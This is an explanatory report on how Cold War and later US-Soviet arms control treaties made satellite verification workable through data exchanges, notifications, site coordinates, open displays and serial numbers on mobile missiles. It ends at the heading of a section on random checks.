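# Cooperative measures for satellite verification: data exchanges, open displays and telemetry sharing

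## What can satellites verify on their own, and where do they need help?

Cooperative measures are steps a state takes under an arms control treaty to make its weapons easier for the other side to monitor from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union began to agree on them in the 1970s, when each relied on satellites, radars and listening stations to check the other's nuclear forces. Over the following decades, they exchanged lists of weapons, assigned numbers to missiles, gave aircraft visible distinguishing features, moved launchers into the open and handed over recordings of missile tests.

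The treaties concerned strategic offensive arms, which in practice means nuclear weapons of intercontinental range. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land. The 1979 SALT II treaty set its minimum range at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull, and a heavy bomber carries bombs or cruise missiles. A launcher holds and fires a missile, and can be a silo (a shaft in the ground), a submarine tube, a truck or a railcar.

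A missile's booster stages carry one or more reentry vehicles on top, each of which takes a warhead back through the atmosphere. Many missiles also have a post-boost vehicle, an upper section that manoeuvres and releases the reentry vehicles one by one. If a missile can send each reentry vehicle to a different target, the vehicles are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that releases them and any devices for getting past defences, so it gives a rough measure of how many warheads a missile could carry.

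A treaty can cap any of these quantities. START I, signed in 1991, capped most of them: 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads and 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight for each side. The official US commentary on START, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, describes a warhead as "not a physical object, but a unit of account". The parties attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type. They counted bombers at a discount, so bombers almost certainly carried more weapons than the treaty attributed to them.

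### The treaties

| Agreement | What it limited | Signed | In force | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I: Interim Agreement | ICBM and SLBM launchers | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Five-year term, to October 1977 |
| SALT I: Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defences | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | US withdrawal, 13 June 2002 |
| SALT II | Launchers and bombers, with a lower ceiling for MIRVs | 18 June 1979 | Never | US political commitment ended May 1986 |
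| INF Treaty | All ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | US withdrawal, 2 August 2019 |
| START I | Missiles, launchers, bombers, warheads, throw-weight | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | Expired 5 December 2009 |
| New START | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers; launchers | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | Expired 5 February 2026 |

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never took effect. Each government still promised to observe it as long as the other did, but President Reagan later ended the American commitment, citing Soviet violations, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. New START lapsed with no legally binding successor,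 according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting evidence about another country's forces. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the country is keeping its promises. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* divides the work into steps. Sensors and inspectors gather data. Analysts sort the data, compare sources and build a picture that will be unclear in places. Political leaders then decide whether the picture shows compliance, and whether an ambiguous activity matters enough to raise with the other government or to answer with new weapons. This last judgement is more political than technical, and leaders would still have to make it even with better cameras.

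No one expects verification to be certain. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect violations that mattered only politically. The Congressional Research Service observes that the two standards turned out to be much alike when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

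Verification also needs a treaty text that describes something observable. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012, but they never agreed on a definition of those warheads. Each side declared whatever number it chose to count. START's inspections and data exchanges were still running at the time, but they could not help because neither government had a rule to compare its observations against.

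### National technical means

National technical means of verification (NTM) are a state's own remote sensors, operated from outside the other state's territory. They include photographic satellites, radars such as the American one on Shemya Island in Alaska, the ships and aircraft that follow missile tests, and antennas that pick up the signals a missile broadcasts in flight. Both superpowers would have run these systems without a treaty, since they supply ordinary military intelligence. Under the treaties, they were also used for verification and gained recognised legal standing.

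Public knowledge of what NTM can do is patchy. The best open source from the Cold War years is the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), the unclassified summary of a secret study by an advisory office of the US Congress. It quotes the Soviet general Alexander Maksimov, who told a military newspaper in 1989 that space reconnaissance could resolve details of 20 to 30 centimetres, enough to pick out every player on a football pitch or to tell whether an American B-1 bomber was carrying missiles. Maksimov may have been boasting, but the main difficulty at any resolution was that a photograph taken in visible light shows only the outside of things, and only at the moment the satellite passes over.

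Secrecy gives the monitoring side one advantage, because a government that plans to cheat cannot know which traces the other side is collecting and has to worry about all of them.

### Why negotiators counted holes in the ground

In the early years, neither superpower was ready to let the other's inspectors move freely through its territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of the 1960s did not ban underground nuclear tests, partly because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections they would need. The State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research for SALT into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

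The solution was to limit things that satellites could count. Satellites can count silos, which are large and fixed, but not the missiles inside them. The ICBMs of that period needed silos, so the number of silos roughly indicated the number of missiles ready to fire. Satellites could also count missile submarines, which the Office of Technology Assessment says cannot be concealed because they are big and depend on conspicuous shipyards and bases. Counting Soviet submarines was easier because a high proportion of the fleet was in port at any given time.

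The limits in the *Interim Agreement* (1972), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, followed this logic closely. The parties agreed not to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. To keep either side from putting much bigger missiles into existing silos, they also agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent, but they set no ceiling on warheads.

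That omission mattered because the United States was adding warheads without adding launchers. It had kept its force at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs since 1967, but it was fitting missiles with MIRVs.

Later negotiators adopted counting rules to make more use of what satellites could see. Under SALT II, once a party had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every operational launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever was in it. Under START I, a deployed launcher counted as holding a missile even when it was empty. Such rules are crude and overcount by design, but they spare the two sides arguments about what a particular silo holds, which satellites could not determine.

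### The two rules of 1972

Counting from orbit works only if the other side does not interfere with the satellites or hide what is being counted. Article V of the Interim Agreement therefore contains two prohibitions, and the ABM Treaty has matching ones. Each party undertakes not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, provided they are used in line with recognised principles of international law, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by those means.

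The non-interference rule, the simpler of the two, bars a party from destroying, blinding or jamming the other's sensors, according to the American commentary on START, which repeats the 1972 wording. Under the proviso about international law, a spy plane that violates a country's airspace gets no protection.

Concealment proved harder to define. The 1972 text does not list forbidden practices, and it exempts each party's "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a state that already did such work under a roof could continue. The American delegation was uneasy enough to put a statement on the record on 20 May 1972 stressing the article's importance for submarines that were fitting out or at their berths.

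SALT II tightened the ban on concealment by applying it to missile tests and prohibiting shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification. START I dropped the word "deliberate" from the ban, so as written, a party could no longer excuse concealment by claiming innocent motives, though the treaty made an exception for shelters and for cover at ICBM bases. The 1972 agreements provided a Standing Consultative Commission for disputes, a joint body in which either government could raise a suspicious activity privately.

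Both rules only prohibit a party from making the satellites' view worse. A government could obey them fully while keeping new missiles in garages it had never been obliged to open. A cooperative measure goes further by requiring the monitored party to do something. START used the term "cooperative measures" narrowly, for displays of weapons in the open at the other side's request. The Congressional Research Service applies it to data exchanges and much else, and this report uses that broad meaning from here on.

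### What the sensors could not settle

Negotiators foresaw that satellites would struggle to verify mobile launchers. In 1972 the United States sought a ban on mobile ICBMs, dropped the demand so that the agreement could be finished, and announced that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. By 1990, 240 of the Soviet Union's 1,373 ICBMs were mobile, either the road-mobile SS-25 or the ten-warhead SS-24, which could travel by rail. Such missiles are designed so that an enemy cannot find them, which helps them survive a war but makes them hard to verify in peacetime. START narrowed the search by requiring road-mobile launchers to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, each with at most ten launchers and no more garage space than the declared number required. The owner had to notify the other side of relocations and exercises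 and, on request, open the garage roofs and bring launchers out for the satellites to see.

Missiles in storage posed a different problem. Newer types came in sealed canisters and needed only simple launch equipment, so a stored spare was closer to being a usable weapon than a spare for a silo had been. American analysts had tried to estimate Soviet production by watching the factories, but satellites were not always overhead, and traffic was so heavy that analysts had trouble telling which vehicles carried treaty-limited missiles. Under START, the parties declared their missiles and where they kept them in an agreed data base, gave each mobile ICBM a unique serial number, and let inspectors watch the gates of the assembly plants around the clock. They also capped spare mobile ICBMs at 250 for each side, but set no comparable cap on spare missiles for silos or submarines, for which they still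 relied mainly on counting launchers.

Satellite pictures cannot show how many warheads are inside a closed silo or submarine tube. The evidence had to come from flight tests, when a missile releases dummy reentry vehicles and broadcasts telemetry, the stream of measurements made on board. This led to a long effort to keep those broadcasts readable and, under START, to exchange the tapes. But tests show how many warheads a missile can carry, and it may be deployed with fewer. The Soviet SS-N-23, a submarine missile, had apparently flown with as many as ten reentry vehicles, and the negotiators planned to count it as four. A submarine with 16 of these missiles would then be counted as having 64 warheads but might carry 160. Telemetry could not show how many were actually loaded, and START gave each side ten inspections a year to check deployed missiles.

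Bombers are large, and nobody was likely to hide a fleet of them, but two aircraft with different missions could look the same from above. The Soviet Tu-95 airframe served for both bombing and reconnaissance, and 31 aircraft of another bomber type, the Myasishchev, flew as tankers. The United States wanted to equip only some of its bombers with nuclear cruise missiles. SALT II introduced the functionally related observable difference (FROD), a feature detectable by national technical means (NTM) that indicates whether an aircraft can perform a mission limited by the treaty. The Soviet Union undertook to give its 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. Some of the equipment that lets a bomber carry cruise missiles is hard to see from outside, so the Office of Technology Assessment thought some form of on-site inspection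 desirable.

The same study compares monitoring to assembling a jigsaw puzzle while an opponent hides some pieces and forges others. Forging one piece is easy enough, but keeping it consistent with every photograph, movement notice and factory record for years is much harder. A written declaration makes this harder still because it commits the forger to a number in advance.

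## How did declared data bases give satellites something to check?

In the 1972 Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze construction of fixed ICBM launchers without stating how many either country had. When American officials explained the agreement to Congress, they used a figure from US intelligence of 1,618 Soviet launchers, including some still under construction. The Soviet delegation never gave a number for its land-based missiles.

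A freeze can work without a declared total. Because the agreement banned new launchers, an analyst who found a fresh excavation in a Soviet missile field had grounds to question it, regardless of whether the Soviets had 1,618 launchers or 1,600.

The Soviet Union kept the size of its forces secret, partly because the secrecy had bargaining value. Anyone could find American missile numbers in congressional testimony, but the United States had to build satellites to learn the Soviet numbers. By declaring its figures, the Soviet Union would have given up this advantage in return for information it could already read. The secrecy extended to its own diplomats. *Cold Dawn* (1973), John Newhouse's history of the first SALT talks, describes how General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on the Soviet team.

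The limits in SALT II probably changed this. They required reductions, and if the two governments started from different totals, they would disagree about how many launchers to scrap. The Soviet side eventually handed over its figures during the talks. According to Strobe Talbott's *Endgame* (1979), the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, told the Americans that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history, and added that this might not be a bad thing.

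### The SALT II memorandum

The resulting memorandum is short. In the version published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), the parties agree on the number of weapons each had in ten categories on 1 November 1978. On the day of signing, each government added its own statement of current figures.

| Category | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
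| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Fixed ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| SLBM launchers with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| Heavy bombers with cruise missiles of over 600 km range | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three categories for ballistic missiles carried by aircraft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

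The Soviet launchers and bombers add up to 2,504. SALT II set a ceiling of 2,400 on entry into force and 2,250 from the start of 1981, so the Soviet Union would have had to remove 104 launchers and bombers, and then another 150. The United States, with 2,283 in June 1979, would have had to remove 33 to meet the 1981 ceiling. Without the memorandum, each government would have calculated the other's reductions from its own estimate of the other's force.

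Analysts could also compare the figures for the two dates. In seven and a half months, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers with MIRVs rose by 32 and the number of submarine tubes with MIRVs rose by 16, while the totals stayed at 1,398 ICBM launchers and 950 submarine tubes. The Soviet Union must therefore have been replacing or converting older launchers, and American photo-interpreters could compare the increase of 32 with the conversions they had seen.

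The declared numbers were useful only if both sides counted the same objects. The agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) settle many unclear cases. The United States still had 177 partly dismantled launchers for retired Atlas and Titan I missiles. A Soviet analyst who counted them would have found 1,231 American ICBM launchers instead of 1,054, so the parties agreed to leave them out. They also agreed to count every ICBM launcher in two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, towards the MIRV ceilings, whatever missile it held. They had to match names too, because the Americans called the Soviet Myasishchev bomber the Bison.

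The parties were to keep the list current through the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that already handled disputes under SALT I. At each regular session, they were to notify each other of changes in the ten categories, and at least twice a year they were to report on launchers they were dismantling or converting. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, told a closed hearing in September 1979 that the two sides already customarily opened their sessions by exchanging the notifications that the SALT I agreements required. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations later published the hearing as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

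Buchheim called the commission a "silent service". Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. Buchheim thought this made the exchanges more candid, though he conceded that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. The commission had completed 15 sessions since it adopted its regulations in May 1973, about one every five months, so the Americans could have waited months for official word of a change in the Soviet force. The treaty never entered into force, so the duty to update the list never took effect.

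A more serious weakness was that the memorandum gave only national totals, without locations. To disprove the figure of 1,398 launchers, the United States would have had to count every ICBM launcher in the Soviet Union and be sure of the result. If the true number had been 1,403, the error would have been about a third of one percent, and two careful analysts might have differed by much more than that.

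Declarations of zero were an exception. Both governments declared that they had no long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft, and one clear photograph of an aircraft carrying such a missile could have contradicted that, wherever the aircraft was.

### From an open question to a claim

Those zeros are a small example of why declarations help. Without a declaration, an analyst can only estimate how many launchers the other side has and revise the estimate with each new picture. An unexpected launcher only means that the estimate was too low. Once the other government has declared a number, the same picture may show that the declaration is wrong, even if the analyst does not know the size of the whole force.

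How easily this happens depends on how finely the declaration divides the force. Suppose a country uses START's rules to declare that one of its road-mobile missile bases includes a fenced area with six launchers and six garages.

Suppose a country declares six launchers at a site, and a satellite photographs four in the open. The picture is consistent with the declaration, because the other two may be in their garages or out on the roads. Any number from zero to six would also be consistent, so even many such pictures cannot prove that the country has only six launchers there.

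A month later, another picture shows eight. This doesn't match the declaration, but the owner might have transferred two launchers from another base. Under START, it would have had to announce the move at least 24 hours before they left and report their arrival within 48 hours. If two days pass without a notice, either the declared number is false or the owner has failed to report a move. Either would be a breach, and the monitoring side can raise it without knowing the other side's total number of launchers.

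If a notice does arrive, it must name the place the launchers came from, which should now have two fewer. Analysts can order a new picture of that place or check the ones they already have. Under the protocol, the report of a completed move must also give a road-mobile launcher's position at least once every four days while it is outside its normal operating area. A false account of the journey would therefore have to match photographs that the launchers' owner has never seen.

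A third picture might show a seventh garage under construction. START did not allow more garage space than the declared launchers needed, so the new garage alone would call for an explanation. A building is also easier for a satellite to photograph than a truck, because it will still be there on the next pass.

The declared total for this small area is six launchers, so two extra would exceed it by a third. The same two would be too small a share of the national total of 1,398 to notice. This is the main reason a list by location is much more useful for satellite verification than a list of totals.

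Repeated satellite passes also help. Suppose the country keeps eight launchers there but is careful, so that more than six stand in the open on only one pass in twenty. The chance that none of 50 usable pictures shows the surplus is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, which leaves a 92 percent chance of catching it at least once. This assumes that the passes are independent, which they may not be, because a government that knows when satellites are due can keep its extra launchers indoors at those hours. A government can also avoid this comparison altogether by keeping the extra launchers at an undeclared site.

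### What START listed

The INF Treaty of 1987 came between SALT II and START. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian history from MIPT's Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, credits it with the first provisions for exchanging full and detailed data on the weapons it covered. The START negotiators extended the practice to intercontinental forces in a Memorandum of Understanding with ten annexes, which formed part of the START treaty.

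The memorandum gave totals as of 1 September 1990, eleven months before signature. The official American analysis, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, summarises these totals. The right-hand column gives the limits each side had to meet within seven years of entry into force.

| Counted under START's rules | United States | Soviet Union | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles (with their launchers) and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
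| Warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | 154 |
| Throw-weight, metric tons | 2,361.3 | 6,626.3 | 3,600 |

The parties to START broke these totals down by facility. For each one, they listed the number and type of weapons the treaty limited, so an analyst could check a national total one facility at a time. The treaty's definition of a facility covered nineteen kinds, including missile and submarine bases, factories, repair shops, storage depots, test ranges, space launch sites and sites where old weapons were displayed.

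The Soviet entries for a base with road-mobile ICBMs, for example, covered the missiles and launchers deployed there, the area in which the launchers could exercise, and each fenced area within it, with its own count of missiles, launchers and garages. A separate entry for the maintenance facility listed spare missiles and launchers, dummy missiles for training, training launchers and the vehicles that load missiles. A photo-interpreter who saw what looked like an extra launcher could therefore check whether it might be a declared training vehicle.

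The United States had no bases for road-mobile ICBMs and entered "NONE" in the data base. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* explains a joint statement in which the parties agreed that, if the United States ever acquired such missiles, it would have to fill in every category that the Soviet Union had filled in. Until then, "NONE" was the easiest entry in the data base to refute, because finding a single base would disprove it.

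Other annexes gave technical data for each type of missile, launcher, bomber and long-range nuclear cruise missile, and the parties appended photographs. Someone measuring an object in a satellite picture could use the listed dimensions to help identify its type. Some of the data, such as the distance between the joints that hold a cruise missile to a bomber, was far too fine for a satellite to measure. Inspectors could check such details at exhibitions, where each side showed examples of its weapons to the other.

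The two sides did not agree that every figure in the data base was correct. The Soviet Union declared a throw-weight of 2,800 kilograms for the SS-N-23 submarine missile. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991), the American side objects that Moscow used the wrong method for a missile of that design, but accepts the number for this missile and reserves the right to dispute the method for any similar missile in future. The data base was "agreed" in the sense that both sides would use its figures for counting, even if they did not believe all of them.

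Much could depend on a figure that satellites could not check, such as the number of warheads on the SS-N-18, another submarine missile. The two governments had attributed seven warheads to it in a joint statement of December 1987, but the memorandum attributed three. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, justified the lower figure in a letter dated 30 December 1990, assuring the Americans that only front sections with three reentry vehicles existed. To support that figure, the United States had the letter and, once the treaty was in force, the right to inspect.

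### Coordinates and site diagrams

A list of named bases is of limited use if the two sides can argue about where a base ends, so the parties exchanged geographic coordinates and site diagrams under a separate agreement. Each diagram marked the facility's boundary, and the diagrams of facilities open to inspection also showed where weapons were stored. They completed the exchange on schedule on 30 August 1991, a month after signing.

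American analysts had presumably found most of these places long before, but the coordinates tied each entry in the data base to a specific spot on the ground. A government therefore could not respond to a picture of a surplus silo by saying that it belonged to another entry.

The parties supplied coordinates for whole facilities, individual silos, and several things that an analyst might otherwise misread. These included silos that housed launch control centres. The United States had worried about such structures in 1973, when it saw new silos of an unfamiliar design being built in Soviet missile fields and the Soviet side explained that they were for command crews. The parties also gave coordinates for heavy bombers converted into ground trainers, because these still look like heavy bombers from above.

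The declared data bases gave positions to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, and at 55 degrees north a minute of longitude is a little over one kilometre, so each position defined a box of roughly two square kilometres. Two similar sites could fall into the same box. Under the US Department of State's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty*, a side that could not tell them apart could ask for clarification, giving its reasons for thinking they looked the same. The owner then had 15 days to describe the difference or give more precise positions.

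### Keeping the list current

A declaration becomes outdated as soon as a party moves something listed in it. When START entered into force on 5 December 1994, the figures in its memorandum were more than four years old. Each party had 30 days to replace them with data for the day of entry into force. After that, it had to send a complete new set within 30 days of the end of each six-month period. A later amendment let a party state that nothing had changed in the annexes that rarely changed, such as those with technical data, instead of resending them.

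Between these full updates, each party had to report individual changes within five days. Each report gave the number and type of weapons, the date, and the location with its coordinates. For mobile ICBMs, it also gave the missile's serial number. If a weapon was lost in an accident, the party that owned it had to report the approximate place and date and, if known, the circumstances. Each event required only one notice, even if it changed several entries.

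A party had to announce a new facility at least 30 days before a weapon limited by the treaty appeared there, and a new missile factory at least 90 days before the first missile came out. It had to report a new silo's position, base and intended missile type within five days of starting to dig. The silo began to count against the treaty's limits once the concrete was in or a year after digging began, whichever came first. A satellite could see the hole throughout that period, but without the notice analysts would have spent months guessing what it was for.

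By 1 February each year, the parties also exchanged plans for how many deployed missiles and bombers they would have at the end of that year. The plans were not binding, but a party that expected to exceed its own figure had to send a correction at least 30 days beforehand. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev had agreed on this exchange at their June 1990 summit. From the plans, each side knew roughly how much scrapping to look for and where the reductions would fall.

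In all, START's notifications came in ten kinds. The American analysis counts the separate notices within each:

| Subject | Separate notices |
|---|---|
| Changes to the data base | 18 |
| Movements of weapons | 17 |
| Throw-weight, in connection with particular flight tests | 4 |
| Conversion or elimination of weapons: plans, start and completion | 7 |
| Cooperative measures, such as requests for open displays | 5 |
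| Flight tests and telemetry | 5 |
| New types and new kinds of weapon | 16 |
| Changes to earlier notices, including new dates | 2 |
| Inspections and continuous monitoring | 25 |
| Operational dispersals | 7 |

That makes 106 different messages that a government might have to send, compared with the ten numbers of SALT II. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the messages were meant to make activities easier to understand when national technical means detected them, and to help inspectors prepare. For example, if a satellite photographs a train on the main line after it has left a missile base, the analyst can use the notice to check how many launchers it should be carrying. If no notice has come, the picture may be evidence of a breach.

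START let road-mobile launchers move within their deployment areas for training or maintenance without notice. A deployment area could be as large as 125,000 square kilometres, not much smaller than England, and a satellite picture of a launcher in a forest anywhere inside it was consistent with the declared data. A launcher could leave the area only for a reason that START recognised, and its owner had to send a notice for an ordinary transfer.

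Most messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one for each government, which the two countries had agreed in 1987 to set up and connect by a permanent line. The treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* required each centre to acknowledge messages within an hour and to express times in Greenwich Mean Time. Analysts needed both sides to use the same time standard so they could match a movement notice with a photograph. Photographs and site diagrams travelled through diplomatic channels, and those of new facilities and weapons had to follow within 48 hours of the notice.

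In a crisis, either party could declare an operational dispersal and send its mobile missiles out of their bases so that they would survive an attack. While the dispersal lasted, that party could suspend most of its notifications. It still had to announce missile launches under a separate agreement, and to report any conversion or elimination of weapons that continued. The negotiators evidently decided that neither government would tell an enemy where its missiles were when it feared a war, and that the parties would have to update the data base afterwards.

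### What the public could read

START's Article VIII allowed either government to publish all the memorandum's data for September 1990, with the photographs. The United States did so when it published the treaty. For the first time, a reader in a library could look up the Soviet government's own count of its missiles at a particular base.

The Soviet side wanted coordinates and site diagrams kept from the public, so both governments promised not to publish the contents of the separate agreement, which the American analysis describes as classified. The United States did not normally classify such information about its own bases, and it kept the right to release whatever was already public. Since the other side's military had the coordinates anyway, the rule can only have kept them from everyone else, including Soviet citizens. The secrecy that Ogarkov had defended in the first SALT talks had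 not quite ended by 1991, but it covered much less.

The two governments left publication of the later updates open and agreed to consult about it before the treaty entered into force. Each said it intended to follow their April 1990 arrangement for INF Treaty data if the other did too. None of these restrictions affected officials who needed the data to carry out the treaty.

### Declarations that satellites could not test

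On the day they signed START, the two governments also exchanged declarations about sea-launched cruise missiles, which the treaty left out. These missiles fly like small pilotless aircraft and can be fired from surface ships or submarines. The Soviet Union had wanted to limit the nuclear ones for most of the negotiations. The United States refused, arguing that they were not strategic weapons and that any limit on them would be inherently unverifiable.

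As a compromise, each side promised to declare every year the maximum number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. Neither would deploy more than 880 in any year. The limit was higher than the number the United States had or planned to have, and it covered only missiles aboard ships and submarines, so each side could keep as many as it liked ashore. Each could also revise its plans up or down every year. They would tell each other in confidence which classes of vessel could carry the missiles, and how many shorter-range missiles (300 to 600 kilometres) they had deployed.

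These promises were politically binding, whereas START was legally binding. If one side broke a promise, the other could respond politically but had no right to enforce it under international law, and either could withdraw without legal penalty. Their legal status was not what made the declarations so hard to check. The Soviet Union gave another politically binding promise the same day, to keep no more than 300 Backfire bombers in its air force and 200 in its navy. Backfires are large and stand on runways, so satellites could count them about as well as the bombers covered by the treaty. Even in 1979, President Brezhnev's confirmation to President Carter that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfires a year gave American analysts a figure to compare with the number of aircraft on airfields.

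Satellites can check very little about sea-launched cruise missiles. The missiles are small and go to sea inside launch tubes or sealed canisters, and the nuclear and conventional versions of the American Tomahawk looked much the same from outside. If a government declared that it would deploy no more than 300 nuclear missiles, a photograph of a sailor loading one would not contradict the declaration, because some were allowed. An analyst would have to count the missiles across a whole fleet and know which were nuclear. The declaration gave no ship-by-ship figures that an analyst could have checked against a single ship.

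The two governments promised to keep looking for effective methods of verification, but according to the American analysis of the declarations, nobody had found any and no talks were under way. In September and October 1991, President Bush and President Gorbachev each announced that they would take tactical nuclear weapons off their ships, and American officials expected both annual declarations to drop to zero. A declared zero would have been the easiest figure to refute on an airfield, but a satellite photograph of a destroyer with its launch tubes closed looks the same whether the number is zero or 880.

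## What did serial numbers on missiles add?

The declarations on sea-launched cruise missiles were hard to refute partly because a single sighting did not prove a violation. Any limit above zero has this weakness, because an inspector who finds a missile cannot tell whether it is one of the permitted ones without knowing how many others there are. For mobile ICBMs, the START negotiators tried to solve this problem by having each side give its missiles serial numbers and report those numbers, with locations, for the agreed data base.

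### The number and where it went

START required a unique identifier on every ICBM for mobile launchers. According to the treaty commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the purpose was to aid verification. Inspectors read the numbers at bases, and resident monitors read them at the gates of missile plants. The requirement is in the fourth paragraph of Article IX, which deals with national technical means. That placement is misleading, because satellites did not read the numbers.

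The rules are in Annex 6 to the treaty's Inspection Protocol, available as the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. A unique identifier was a production number of letters and digits that the owner used on only one missile, or a copy of that number. The owner applied it "using its own technology", so a serial number that a Soviet factory already stencilled on a missile could serve as the identifier. The United States supplied no label or device, and the annex set no minimum size for the characters.

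Only mobile missiles carried these numbers, because START limited the missiles themselves. Each side could keep at most 250 spares, so it mattered whether a missile in storage was new or already on the list. For missiles in silos and on submarines, the parties counted launchers, and neither government ever had to destroy a particular missile. Mobile launchers were also harder to count from orbit, which made a separate check on their missiles more valuable.

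The serial number rule covered the Soviet SS-24 and SS-25 and the American Peacekeeper. The Peacekeeper stood in silos, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that the parties treated it as a mobile missile. Each Peacekeeper therefore needed a serial number, spares counted towards the cap, and Soviet monitors could watch the plant at Promontory, Utah, that assembled its first stages.

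If a missile was transported in stages, its owner put the number on the first stage. Soviet mobile missiles were more awkward to number because they were kept in sealed launch canisters. For missiles that already existed when the two presidents signed the treaty, the number went only on the canister, so it identified the canister rather than the missile inside. Missiles that left the factory later had one number on the canister and another on the first stage. The owner had to report the two numbers as a pair and could not change either.

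Pairing the canister number with the first-stage number made it riskier to hide a different missile in a numbered canister, but inspectors could seldom check the pairing because they normally saw only the canister. They could read the first-stage number if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the owner took the missile out to destroy it. A government that had switched missiles might therefore go undetected for years, but it would have to switch them back before elimination or destroy the wrong missile in front of inspectors.

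### Following one missile

The reporting rules in the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* gave each mobile missile a traceable history. Suppose a new SS-25 is ready to leave the assembly plant at Votkinsk, where American monitors watch the gate. Before it leaves, the Soviets tell the monitors the missile's serial number. They then notify Washington within five days.

The missile then travels to a base, and within 48 hours of its arrival the Soviet side reports its serial number, the places and dates of departure and arrival, and the mode of transport. If the missile later moves to another base on its launcher, the advance notice gives only the number of launchers leaving, and Washington learns only after they arrive which missiles they carried. At least 30 days before it begins destroying the missile, the Soviet side sends the serial number again, with the place and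 scheduled date.

For missiles that already existed when START entered into force, each side had 30 days to list every missile's serial number and location, or its destination if it was in transit. The reporting could be very detailed. If a party cut segments of propellant out of a missile's first stage during static testing on the ground, it had to send a notice each time it removed one, giving the missile's number and the length of the stage that remained.

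American analysts could check these reports against each other without leaving Washington. They might find a serial number reported at one base when the last notice had placed it at another, or a missile listed again after its owner had reported it destroyed. Totals alone would hide such mistakes. If a base lost one missile and gained another without reporting either move, its total would still be correct, but its list of serial numbers would be wrong.

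This kind of bookkeeping only compares the owner's statements with one another, so a government that invented a consistent history for every missile would pass. Satellites could confirm, for example, that three launchers had arrived at a base on the reported day, but not which missiles they carried.

Inspectors had to visit a missile to confirm that it carried the reported number. The Congressional Research Service describes on-site inspections under these treaties as a way to confirm the information that the two sides exchanged, and the identifiers gave inspectors something specific to check. They could read the numbers when they checked the initial data, on later visits to check updates (up to 15 a year), at new facilities, after large exercises and during eliminations. The host's escort chose where they stood, but they had to be able to read the number accurately from there. If the number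 was out of sight, the owner had to repeat it on a part of the missile or canister that inspectors could see.

Inspectors at a base could compare the serial numbers on the missiles with the list for that site. A missile needed an explanation if it had no number, had the same number as another missile, or was listed in the database at another site, even if the country was within its overall limit.

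### What a random check can find

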